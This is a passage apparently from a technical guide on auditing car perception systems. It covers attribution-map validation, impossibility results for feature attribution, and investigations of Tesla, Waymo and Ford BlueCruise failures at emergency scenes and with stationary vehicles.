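
| Method | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
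| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Every method highlighted the tag for the faulty model, but also highlighted it fairly strongly for the normal one. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag better for the normal model, which ignored it (0.76), than for the faulty model, which relied on it (0.71). Someone who saw only the map could easily report a fault that didn't exist.

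Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag, but it also did worst when Adebayo and Gilmer's team randomised the weights in 2018. It tends to highlight sharp edges, and a printed tag has many of them. It would have ranked first in a planted-fault test on the faulty model alone, so the auditor always needs to test a normal model as well.

None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. TCAV, which tests concepts that the user chooses, found the tag and the stripes without raising false alarms but also had trouble detecting the blur. This is worrying for road audits, because fog, glare and rain resemble the blur more than they resemble the tag.

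The researchers also made maps from images without the cue, as an auditor who didn't suspect it would, and concluded that the methods could not conclusively reveal the fault. The results may be slightly more encouraging than that. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity between the faulty and normal models' maps for hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak. The maps did differ, but an auditor would need a normal model for comparison to notice. A regulator might have a suitable pair of models if the failures began with a particular software update, though two versions usually differ in many other ways. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this.

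To test a method for the hazard-light question, a manufacturer could train a copy of its detector to ignore stopped cars whenever their hazard lights are on. The auditor would first confirm the fault. If the copy finds 200 cars with their lights off and misses 180 of them when an editor switches the lights on, the fault is strong. The auditor would then check whether the method points to the lights in the faulty copy but not in a normal one. Outsiders can run the same test on a public detector, but the differences that Padmanabhan and colleagues found between detectors make the result weaker evidence about the manufacturer's.

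### Repeat with other methods and settings

Different methods often disagree about the same decision, and an auditor who tries only one won't discover this. Chapagai and colleagues ranked chest X-ray findings by how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. For one network, the rankings from Grad-CAM and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME's rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.45 with the other two. For the other network, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, but Grad-CAM differed from both.

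Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading. Grad-CAM and SHAP gave largely similar explanations for the first network, but neither distinguished correct findings from wrong ones at the training hospital.

Settings that look trivial can change the result. In Florez-Zela's paper, the largest share of the image removed is 50% in the text but 30% in the list of parameters. Ending the deletion curve for the stopped car at 30% would raise its average from 0.175 to 0.255, even with the same map. The auditor should vary the fill or baseline, the random seed and the exact frame, then report the full range of results. If two methods highlight the hazard lights and a third highlights the road, the report should include all three maps. The auditor can then test both the lights and the road by editing them in the image.

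### What the impossibility results rule out

Better software won't remove all these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one family of methods can do no better than guessing at some questions an auditor would ask. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when each input affects the output separately, each input gets the contribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

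Suppose two detectors each take a single input, the brightness of a taillight. Both score the car 0.05 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.55 at the actual brightness of 0.6. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in score, so brightness gets an attribution of 0.50 in both detectors. But if the light became slightly brighter, one detector's score could rise to 0.60 while the other's dropped to 0.45. An auditor therefore can't tell from the attribution how a brighter light would change the score.

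The general result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether small changes in brightness affect the score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting no effect when there is none. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for both. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better combination than that.

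The theorem applies if the model could be any function in a rich enough class, such as the class of ordinary neural networks, and if the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the auditor cares about. It describes the worst case, so integrated gradients may still work well on a particular detector, but the auditor can't tell from the attribution whether they do. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or D-RISE, but that doesn't make them reliable.

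Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three datasets of small images. All the methods they tried, including plain gradients and LIME, performed close to random guessing. But they tested the effects of single pixels, and the effect of a whole taillight may be easier to infer.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs tend to occur together, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the same inputs differently. For example, stopped cars often have their hazard lights on, so one detector might rely on the lights and an equally accurate one on the car's outline. A ranking that is true of one detector could be false of the other, even if both were trained on the same data.

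### Whether explanations help people diagnose a model

A faithful explanation doesn't help an auditor who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for experiments with three image classifiers. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers, and most also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly in the last of three sessions.

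| Task | No maps | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a bias towards the background | 62.9 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Telling leaves apart | 78.6 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Photographs, half of them misclassified | 58.8 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Maps helped a lot when the classifier was relying on snow or grass behind the animal. In the third task, the one most like investigating a crash, none of the six methods did better than having no maps over the three sessions as a whole. Faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods would help.

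*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests a reason. The maps, however faithful, were least useful when the important regions of the two classes looked alike. They showed participants where the evidence was but not what the classifier had found there. The same would probably happen if a detector found one stopped car and missed another, and both maps highlighted the rear of the car.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the researchers didn't warn participants about a possible shortcut, the median answer for faulty classifiers was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty models. When the researchers did warn participants, only those who used TCAV had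 a median of 2. About half the participants had trained a model before, so inexperience only partly accounts for these results.

Many studies do something easier and ask people for their opinions of saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a 2026 paper, 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Petsiuk and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two detectors' maps looked better, and 50.2% of answers favoured the more accurate detector, against 27.4% for the other. A regulator shouldn't accept either kind of result as evidence that people can use the maps to find faults.

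### Validate the method for one purpose

The negative results mostly concern open-ended use, in which somebody looks at a map and hopes to notice whatever is wrong. An auditor with a precise question is in a much better position. Bilodeau and colleagues show that simply running the model on many altered inputs can answer such a question reliably. For one input, the chance of detecting an effect with n random queries is

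1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

δ is the size of the range to search, ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and L is 1, five queries give a 92% chance. If L is 10, the auditor needs 57 queries for a 90% chance. L is usually unknown for a real detector, so the auditor should allow a generous margin. The number of queries needed also rises steeply with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and L equal to 1, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed a 90% chance. This is a good reason to test hazard lights, distance and ambient light as controlled factors instead of searching through every pixel.

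Explanation methods can still help to choose those factors, and a planted-fault test can show how well a method does this. Suppose the method is run on night images of stopped cars, and it points to the hazard lights in 46 of 50 images for the faulty copy of the model and 3 of 50 for the normal copy. The auditor could reasonably use the method to look for reliance on hazard lights at night, but the result would not support using it in fog or to look for a shortcut based on the road surface.

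### Who computes the explanation

An expert with three methods, four fills or baselines and five frames from a crash can make 60 maps and show a court only one. A manufacturer would prefer a map that points to a one-off patch of glare, while an injured person's lawyer would prefer one that points to a fault in the whole fleet, and both could choose a map without falsifying anything. A regulator that has already opened an investigation may also favour the map that justifies it. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

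The best protection is for the auditor to write down the methods, settings, frames and pass marks before anyone makes a map. Florez-Zela fixed the confidence groups before computing any explanations. Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses in advance and reported that the most important one, that maps would improve error detection, had failed. The audit report should list every run, including those that showed nothing.

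Ideally, the auditor or an independent laboratory runs the method. If the manufacturer has to run it because the weights can't leave its premises, the auditor should supply the code and images and require the raw scores as well as the finished maps. The auditor can also include a few images twice under different names. If the scores for the copies differ by more than rounding error, something in the process changed between runs.

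All the checks must use one fixed, identified version of the model, ideally the one from the crashed vehicle. The fingerprints that identify it should also cover the code that resizes the images and applies the detection threshold, because a change to either step can alter the result. The auditor should make the randomised copy from the same version and record the seed. If an over-the-air update replaces the model during the audit, the auditor must repeat the checks before reporting on the new version.

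## Investigating failures around emergency vehicles and flashing lights

Between January 2018 and July 2021, Teslas driving on Autopilot hit vehicles at eleven scenes where first responders were already dealing with a crash. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, in August 2021 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. By then, according to *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA had found six more such crashes, some involving road-maintenance trucks. It had also dropped a crash in Laguna Beach because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. That left 16 crashes, all on controlled-access highways.

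In most of the crashes, the car detected something very late, and the forward collision warning sounded just before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car covers about 230 metres in that time. It needs about 90 metres to stop on a dry road, according to the stopping-distance formula in the NIST study and assuming a one-second reaction time.

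NHTSA had detailed data on the drivers in eleven of the crashes. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no driver-engagement alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all. The drivers had apparently done everything Autopilot required without watching the road.

### What NHTSA concluded, and what it left out

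NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, concluding in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with controls that encouraged too much trust. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether that remedy was working.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. It could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those 109 crashes and for less than two seconds in only eight.

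NHTSA published very little about perception. Its closing analysis mentions crashes in which a car encountered something outside Autopilot's capabilities, and gives "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning" as examples. These are different failures, and the analysis doesn't report how many of the 211 crashes involved each. The agency had asked manufacturers how their systems detect first-responder scenes, and had compared Autopilot's detection and response with other systems on the road, but it published no results from either.

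NHTSA had also asked Tesla in October 2021 about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. Tesla evidently thought detection was worth improving, though that doesn't show that poor detection caused the crashes. Tesla's answers might show whether it did, but they aren't public. Late in the investigation, the public file listed NHTSA's letters to Tesla and several memos about confidentiality, but no answers from the company.

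The crash pattern can't show that the lights mattered either. NHTSA selected the 16 crashes because they happened at emergency or road-maintenance scenes, so flashing lights would be common among them even if they had no effect. To find out, the agency would need to know how often Teslas passed such scenes safely and how often they hit stopped vehicles with no lights flashing, as in the Laguna Beach crash. Removing that crash made sense for defining the pattern, but an auditor needs crashes like it for comparison.

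### What flashing lights do to a detector

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) looked for a technical explanation. They used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems to film cars fitted with emergency lights. Two were Level 2 systems, one from a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and one from an unnamed manufacturer, and the other five were simpler products that warn the driver about hazards. They then ran four public detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the footage.

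In one test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with the Civic's red and blue lights off for the first half and on for the second. The scores for the car held steady above 0.9 while the lights were off. They fluctuated once the lights were on, and those from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fell below 0.4 at times. SSD scored the car at 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and at 0.03 in one with them on, though the 0.03 doesn't represent its usual score with the lights on.

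In another camera's footage of a blue light, the scores from all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. Feldman and colleagues measured the same frequency when they pointed a light sensor at the same kind of light in a laboratory. The frequency stayed the same for white, silver, yellow and red cars. This is the best evidence in the study that the lights caused the swings in the scores, because few other things in the scene would repeat at that rate.

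The size of the effect depended heavily on the light. The researchers tested 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue light and seven from a red-and-blue one. With the blue light, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red-and-blue light, it scored the car below 0.4 in about 20% of frames.

Darkness made the swings larger. A phone camera five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta filmed it every 15 minutes as daylight faded. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, the scores stayed high even in the dark. At a threshold of 0.5, the car would have remained detected throughout this test. Slower shutter speeds also made the scores less stable, but changing the frame rate had no effect.

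Feldman and colleagues used Tesla's camera but had no access to Tesla's own detector, and they say their findings may not match the real causes of the Tesla crashes. They tested distances only up to 30 metres, far less than a car needs to stop from highway speed. Scores fell as distance increased from 10 to 30 metres, so the problem could be worse at the longer distances that matter on a highway.

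When the researchers reported their results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" in some circumstances when emergency lights were flashing ahead. This reply is evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't confirm that falling detector scores are the cause, since a system can detect a vehicle correctly and still respond badly to it.

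### From a flickering score to a crash

A detection score that dips and recovers does not obviously explain why a car would fail to brake for eight seconds. Even with the red and blue light, Faster R-CNN scored the car it was detecting at 0.4 or higher in about 80% of frames. If the light flashes 1.3 times a second, a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 22 metres per flash, so its detector would have several good chances to detect the vehicle ahead before it was too late to stop.

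Feldman and colleagues added three public trackers to Faster R-CNN to see whether tracking would make up for gaps in detection, and found that none compensated for the drops. They measured this by the confidence score, but whether the track survived matters more for planning. An auditor who repeats this test should record both.

The drops would be more serious in a system that requires a long run of good detections before it brakes. Suppose the score is above the threshold for 0.4 seconds of each flash and below it for the rest. A rule that requires 0.3 seconds of continuous detection would confirm the vehicle during the first flash, but one that requires 0.5 seconds would never confirm it. A manufacturer might well choose the stricter rule to avoid braking unnecessarily, and nobody could tell from the detector's average score that this rule kept the system from confirming flashing vehicles.

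### Four rival explanations

Feldman and colleagues favour flare as the explanation. Flare is the streaks and haze that form when bright light scatters inside a lens. It changed the car's colours in the image and could hide the car's outline. The camera may also shorten its exposure in response to the bright light, which would darken the rest of the car. The researchers compared the colours of two frames, but this can't distinguish flare from a shorter exposure.

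Another possibility is that the detectors had seldom seen such vehicles in training. The researchers found few night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on, and the large driving dataset they started from lacked them. They therefore added artificial lights to about 27,500 night images and retrained three detectors on a set that included these images. They also built a filter to remove the flare before detection. The table gives the average score for cars in real videos of emergency vehicles, with the share of detections scoring above 0.5 in brackets.

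| Detector | Original | Filter only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.48 (46%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.46 (39%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.56 (56%) |

The filter alone helped none of the detectors. Four existing flare-removal methods did no better with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, where the best average scores were 0.51 and 0.59. Retraining alone greatly improved Faster R-CNN, which seems to support the training explanation for that detector. However, some of the gain may come from the tens of thousands of ordinary road scenes in the retraining data, since all three detectors had originally learned from COCO's everyday photographs. Retraining another copy on the same images without the artificial lights would show how much, but the comparison lacks this important control.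 The filter's failure also doesn't rule out flare as a cause, because a filter can damage an image while removing the flare.

The system may instead have detected the vehicle but discarded the detection or not braked because the vehicle was stationary. Some manufacturers design their systems this way to avoid false alarms. In that case, the lights would be irrelevant. Emergency vehicles at a crash scene are usually parked, so crashes would cluster at such scenes whether or not the lights contributed. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why radar didn't prevent the crashes in cars that had it.

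NHTSA cited driver inattention, which explains why nobody took over when the car failed to slow down, but not why the car failed to slow down. It is therefore compatible with any of the other three explanations.

### A test that separates them

An auditor could test these explanations on a track with one vehicle that has emergency lights, under all eight combinations of lights on or off, darkness or daylight, and the vehicle moving or stopped. A trained driver would supervise every run and brake only at a fixed safety limit, which removes driver inattention from the comparison. The auditor would record the detector's pre-threshold scores, the tracks, the planner's input and the braking.

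| Explanation | Lights on instead of off | Darkness instead of daylight | Stopped instead of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | Scores fall in time with the flashes | The fall is larger | Little change in scores |
| Rare training examples | Scores fall | The fall is larger if night examples were rarer | Little change, unless the training data showed mostly moving ones |
| Suppression of stationary objects | No change | No change | Scores stay high but the car doesn't brake |
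| Driver inattention | No change in the system's output | No change | No change |

It is worth testing all eight combinations, because the causes may work together. Suppose the auditor does 20 runs of each and counts how often the car brakes in time:

| Condition | Lights off | Lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, moving | 20 | 20 |
| Daylight, stopped | 20 | 19 |
| Darkness, moving | 20 | 19 |
| Darkness, stopped | 19 | 11 |

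The lights make almost no difference except when the vehicle is stopped in the dark, where they increase the number of failures from one to nine. If the lights had no effect, a gap that large would appear less than once in a hundred tests. Changing one condition at a time from a daylight baseline would not have revealed this effect.

The scores from the same runs would help explain the result. If the lights lower the score as much for a moving vehicle in the dark as for a stopped one, the detector has the same weakness in both cases, and a later part of the system causes the failure to appear only with stopped vehicles. For example, the planner might require a higher score before it brakes for a stationary object. Neither flare nor suppression would then be the whole cause, and retraining the detector and changing the planner's rule would both be reasonable repairs.

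Speed complicates the comparison between stopped and moving vehicles. At 80 km/h, the test car closes in more slowly on a vehicle moving in the same direction than on a stopped one. If the auditor raises the test car's speed to compensate, a rule that depends on that speed may switch on or off. Running the moving condition with the test car at both speeds would show whether this matters.

Standard car tests can't replace these investigations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave several Tesla models "superior" grades for avoiding forward collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why aren't automatic braking systems stopping deadly Tesla crashes* (2021). Those tests didn't reveal whatever went wrong at the crash scenes.

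Flare and a shortage of training examples would produce nearly the same results on the track, so the auditor would need edited images to tell them apart. The auditor could take a night frame with the lights off and make two versions, one with haze and streaks across the car but no visible light bar, and one with lit lamps on the roof but no haze. If only the haze lowers the score, the evidence favours flare. If only the lamps lower it, that would suggest the network had not learned what a vehicle with lit emergency lights looks like. The 1.3 Hz rhythm can't distinguish the two causes, because both flare and an unfamiliar appearance would come and go with the flashes.

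### What maps and features would add

Flashing lights create a natural experiment, which is rare in a crash recording, because frames a fraction of a second apart show the same vehicle with its lamps bright and then dim. At 1.3 flashes a second, the brightest and dimmest frames are about 0.4 seconds apart. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 11 metres in that time, so the vehicle ahead will look slightly larger in the later frame. Comparing each bright frame with the dim ones before and after it largely corrects for this. Anyone who can rerun the detector on the crash footage can make the comparison without editing any images.

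Attribution maps can add some detail if flare is the suspected cause. If the map highlights the rear of the vehicle in the dim frame but not in the bright one, the detector has probably lost the evidence it was using there. A method that keeps negative contributions could also show whether the lamps lowered the score. But haze can cover the whole image, and maps show such widespread effects poorly. A better test is to copy the rear of the vehicle from the dim frame into the bright one. If the score recovers, the flare had hidden something the detector needed.

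Feature analysis would be more useful for the training explanation. The auditor could look for features that respond to the backs of vehicles and check whether they stay active when the lamps are bright. If they do, and the score still falls, the network has recognised the vehicle's parts but something else is lowering the score, perhaps a feature for street lamps or traffic lights that becomes active at the same moment. The auditor could test this by setting that feature back to its value in the dim frame and rerunning the rest of the network.

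Neither method would help much when the system suppresses stationary objects, because the detector may have worked correctly. Logs of the tracks and the planner's input are the right evidence for this failure.

Internal explanations of the detector could show when the car first had enough evidence to warn the driver, but not whether the driver was paying attention. If the scores passed the threshold six seconds before impact but the car warned the driver only one second before, the driver's inattention and the late warning are both part of the cause.

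### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Driverless cars have similar problems, and driver inattention can't explain them. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about what it called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to fix the problem immediately. It planned to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

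As part of a package of policy changes on July 30, NHTSA asked for public comments on how automated vehicles should interact with emergency responders. Mondaq reports that a bill introduced in Congress would require emergency hotlines, ways to keep the vehicles out of certain areas, and enforceable performance standards.

The letter names no companies and gives no number of incidents. It describes "the inability to detect and appropriately respond" to these scenes as a functional insufficiency, the engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Combining detection and response makes sense for the public, since a blocked ambulance is equally late either way, but telling them apart is what matters most to an auditor. A car that drives through flares may not have detected them, while one that stops in front of an ambulance may have detected it perfectly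 and stopped anyway. Stopping is often the safest response to a confusing scene, but here it's the wrong one. If so, training on more images of ambulances wouldn't fix the problem.

Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 illustrate the difference. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, so the fault was in the response rather than the detection. The other recall concerns cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA describes the planned remedy as an update to detect when the car is in such a zone and to avoid entering one, which suggests that detection was at least part of that problem.

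### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought other incidents were likely.

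Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that listed 19 incidents. She asked whether Waymo had a software fix and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed a recall report on December 10, 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on too early, so the defect was not a failure to detect the flashing lights. Waymo's software has a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this change, the software could classify a car that was yielding to a bus as blocking it, and move the car. The feature existed before this release, but the problem appeared only afterward.

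This is the simplest kind of internal explanation. An attribution map of the bus's lights would probably have shown nothing wrong, since the car had already responded to the bus. Waymo's explanation also has consequences that an outsider could check. If it is correct, the cars should wait when Waymo reruns the recorded approaches with the version from before August, or with the new version and the feature for priority vehicles switched off. The published recall report contains neither result, so the public has to rely on Waymo's account of the cause. That account is plausible, but Waymo had the data and an interest in a cause that it could fix quickly.

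Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that, on a clear morning, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

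The remote assistant made an error, but the question is also evidence about perception. The car had stopped, so its software had detected some reason to wait, but it apparently had not determined whether the signals were active, even in daylight. Flashing lights are difficult because any single frame may catch a lamp while it is off, so the software has to combine several frames to detect the flashing. The stop arms don't have that problem, which makes the uncertainty harder to understand.

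To find the cause, an investigator would need the software's own score for "signals active", the images the assistant saw, and the rule for combining the score with the assistant's answer. If the score was 0.5, the perception model needs improvement. If it was 0.9 and a single "No" from the assistant overrode it, the rule is at fault, and the car would have done better without consulting the assistant. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

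In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the recall update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

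A majority of incidents after the update does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, about two months before it completed the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in eight months of school afterwards, most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about three. The rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be fairer still, and Waymo could probably calculate it from its logs.

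Even a large fall would not explain why the later incidents happened. NHTSA intends to determine their causes, and the January incident suggests they may not share a single cause. For each incident, the agency could ask Waymo whether the car had identified a school bus, whether it had marked the lights or the stop arm as active, and whether a prediction, a rule or a person's answer then led it to drive on.

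## Investigating failures to brake for stationary objects

Cars under software control also hit stopped vehicles that have no emergency lights. A design that ignores stationary objects was one of several possible explanations for the Tesla crashes. Investigators have confirmed that Ford's BlueCruise has such a design, though it explains less of the two fatal crashes than it first seems to.

### Why stopped objects are hard

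Radar measures how fast an object is approaching, so it is good at picking out moving traffic. But when a car travels at 70 mph, stationary signs, bridges and stopped cars ahead all approach it at 70 mph. The radar has to separate them mainly by position, and it measures angles rather coarsely. At 150 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object sideways by 2.6 metres, which is most of a lane. At the same distance, a bridge five metres above the road appears less than two degrees above the road surface, so a radar that measures height poorly may place the bridge in the car's path.

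A camera can distinguish a car from a bridge, but it has trouble detecting whether a distant car is moving. At 30 pixels per degree, a car 150 metres ahead is about 21 pixels wide. If the car is stationary and the camera approaches at 75 mph, the car's image grows by about half a pixel in a tenth of a second. If the car is moving in the same direction at 60 mph, its image grows by about a tenth of a pixel. At night, the camera may capture only a pair of lights.

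Both sensors improve as the car gets closer, but cruise control brakes more gently than emergency braking, so it has to start sooner. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, stopping from 75 mph on a dry road takes about 80 metres at full braking and nearly 190 metres at a gentle 3 m/s². Cruise control therefore has to act on detections made from farther away, which are less certain.

False alarms are a serious problem because fixed objects vastly outnumber stopped cars. Suppose a fleet approaches 20 stopped cars and a million signs, bridges and barriers in a year:

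| Detection threshold | Stopped cars it brakes for | Fixed objects it brakes for |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 16 | 100 |
| High | 10 | 10 |

The low threshold correctly classifies 99.9% of fixed objects, yet nearly all the braking it causes is needless. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches six more stopped cars, with 15 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from medium to low catches three more, with 300 extra false alarms for each. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a rear-end crash, so even a designer who cares only about safety might choose the medium threshold.

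In a Level 2 car, the designer can also count on the driver to catch what the system misses. That makes a high threshold look acceptable, but it is acceptable only if drivers keep watching the road.

Many systems reduce false alarms by requiring the camera and radar to agree, but they then miss any object that either sensor misses. If radar detects 95% of stopped cars at night and the camera detects 80%, a system that requires both detects 76%, assuming the two sensors' misses are independent.

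### The BlueCruise crashes

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius, and both died. Hands-free BlueCruise was on in both Fords, and neither car's records show any braking or evasive steering before impact, by the driver or the system. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks after it happened, from the Ford driver's post on an online forum.

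NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2024) and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, in January 2025. The case centres on a design choice described in the upgrade notice, NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford designed its adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, not to respond to reported stationary objects when the car approaches at 62 mph or more. Ford chose this because of the risk of false detections at long distances.

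The NTSB gives the cut-off as above 65 mph, not 62. Both cars were going well over either speed, so the discrepancy doesn't affect these crashes, but it would matter for a crash at 64 mph. An auditor should ask for the rule as written in the software version the car was running.

The NTSB also explains that the rule treats a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, and a track test in which the lead car slows to a stop could go perfectly without testing it. Drivers could also be misled, because a system that reliably stops behind slowing traffic gives them no reason to expect it to ignore a parked car. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but doesn't mention the speed cut-off.

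### What the rule explains

The cars were traveling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, so the rule is enough to explain why cruise control did not slow either one. The rule acts after detection and would have produced the same result with a perfect detector, so no attribution map of the detector would reveal it.

Track tests can reveal a written rule even to someone with no access to the software, because a rule causes a sudden change in performance as speed rises, while a detector's performance usually declines gradually. If the car slowed for a parked dummy vehicle in 18 of 20 runs at 60 mph but in none of 20 at 67 mph, the sharp drop would point strongly to a rule. Runs at 63 and 64 mph would also show whether NHTSA or the NTSB has the right cut-off.

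However, the data from Philadelphia show that the rule was not the only problem. The car's BlueCruise module stored two seconds of combined camera and radar output from before the crash:

| Seconds to impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the system |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
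| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The system first reported the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact. Even if Ford had removed the rule, maximum braking by cruise control from that moment would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 mph. This suggests that the late detection mattered more than the rule in the Philadelphia crash.

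However, the car tracks several objects, but the module stores data only about the one selected as the vehicle ahead, so the software may have been tracking the Elantra earlier without selecting it. The selection step evidently doesn't exclude every stationary vehicle at that speed, since it eventually selected the Elantra, but the stored data can't show whether the detector or the selection step caused the delay.

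The module also saved a camera image from one second before impact, when the system was reporting no vehicle. The Elantra is visible in it, about 100 feet (30 metres) away, with what looks like a person standing beside it. An auditor would most like to rerun this frame through the detector, but the module saved it at 120 by 160 pixels, too coarse even for the NTSB to tell whether the Elantra's rear lights were on. A score or attribution map made from the saved image would be weak evidence of what the network did with the original.

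### Automatic emergency braking

The 62 mph rule does not apply to automatic emergency braking, which is a separate function. According to the owner's manual, it can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach. It also failed in both crashes, so something other than the 62 mph rule must explain those failures.

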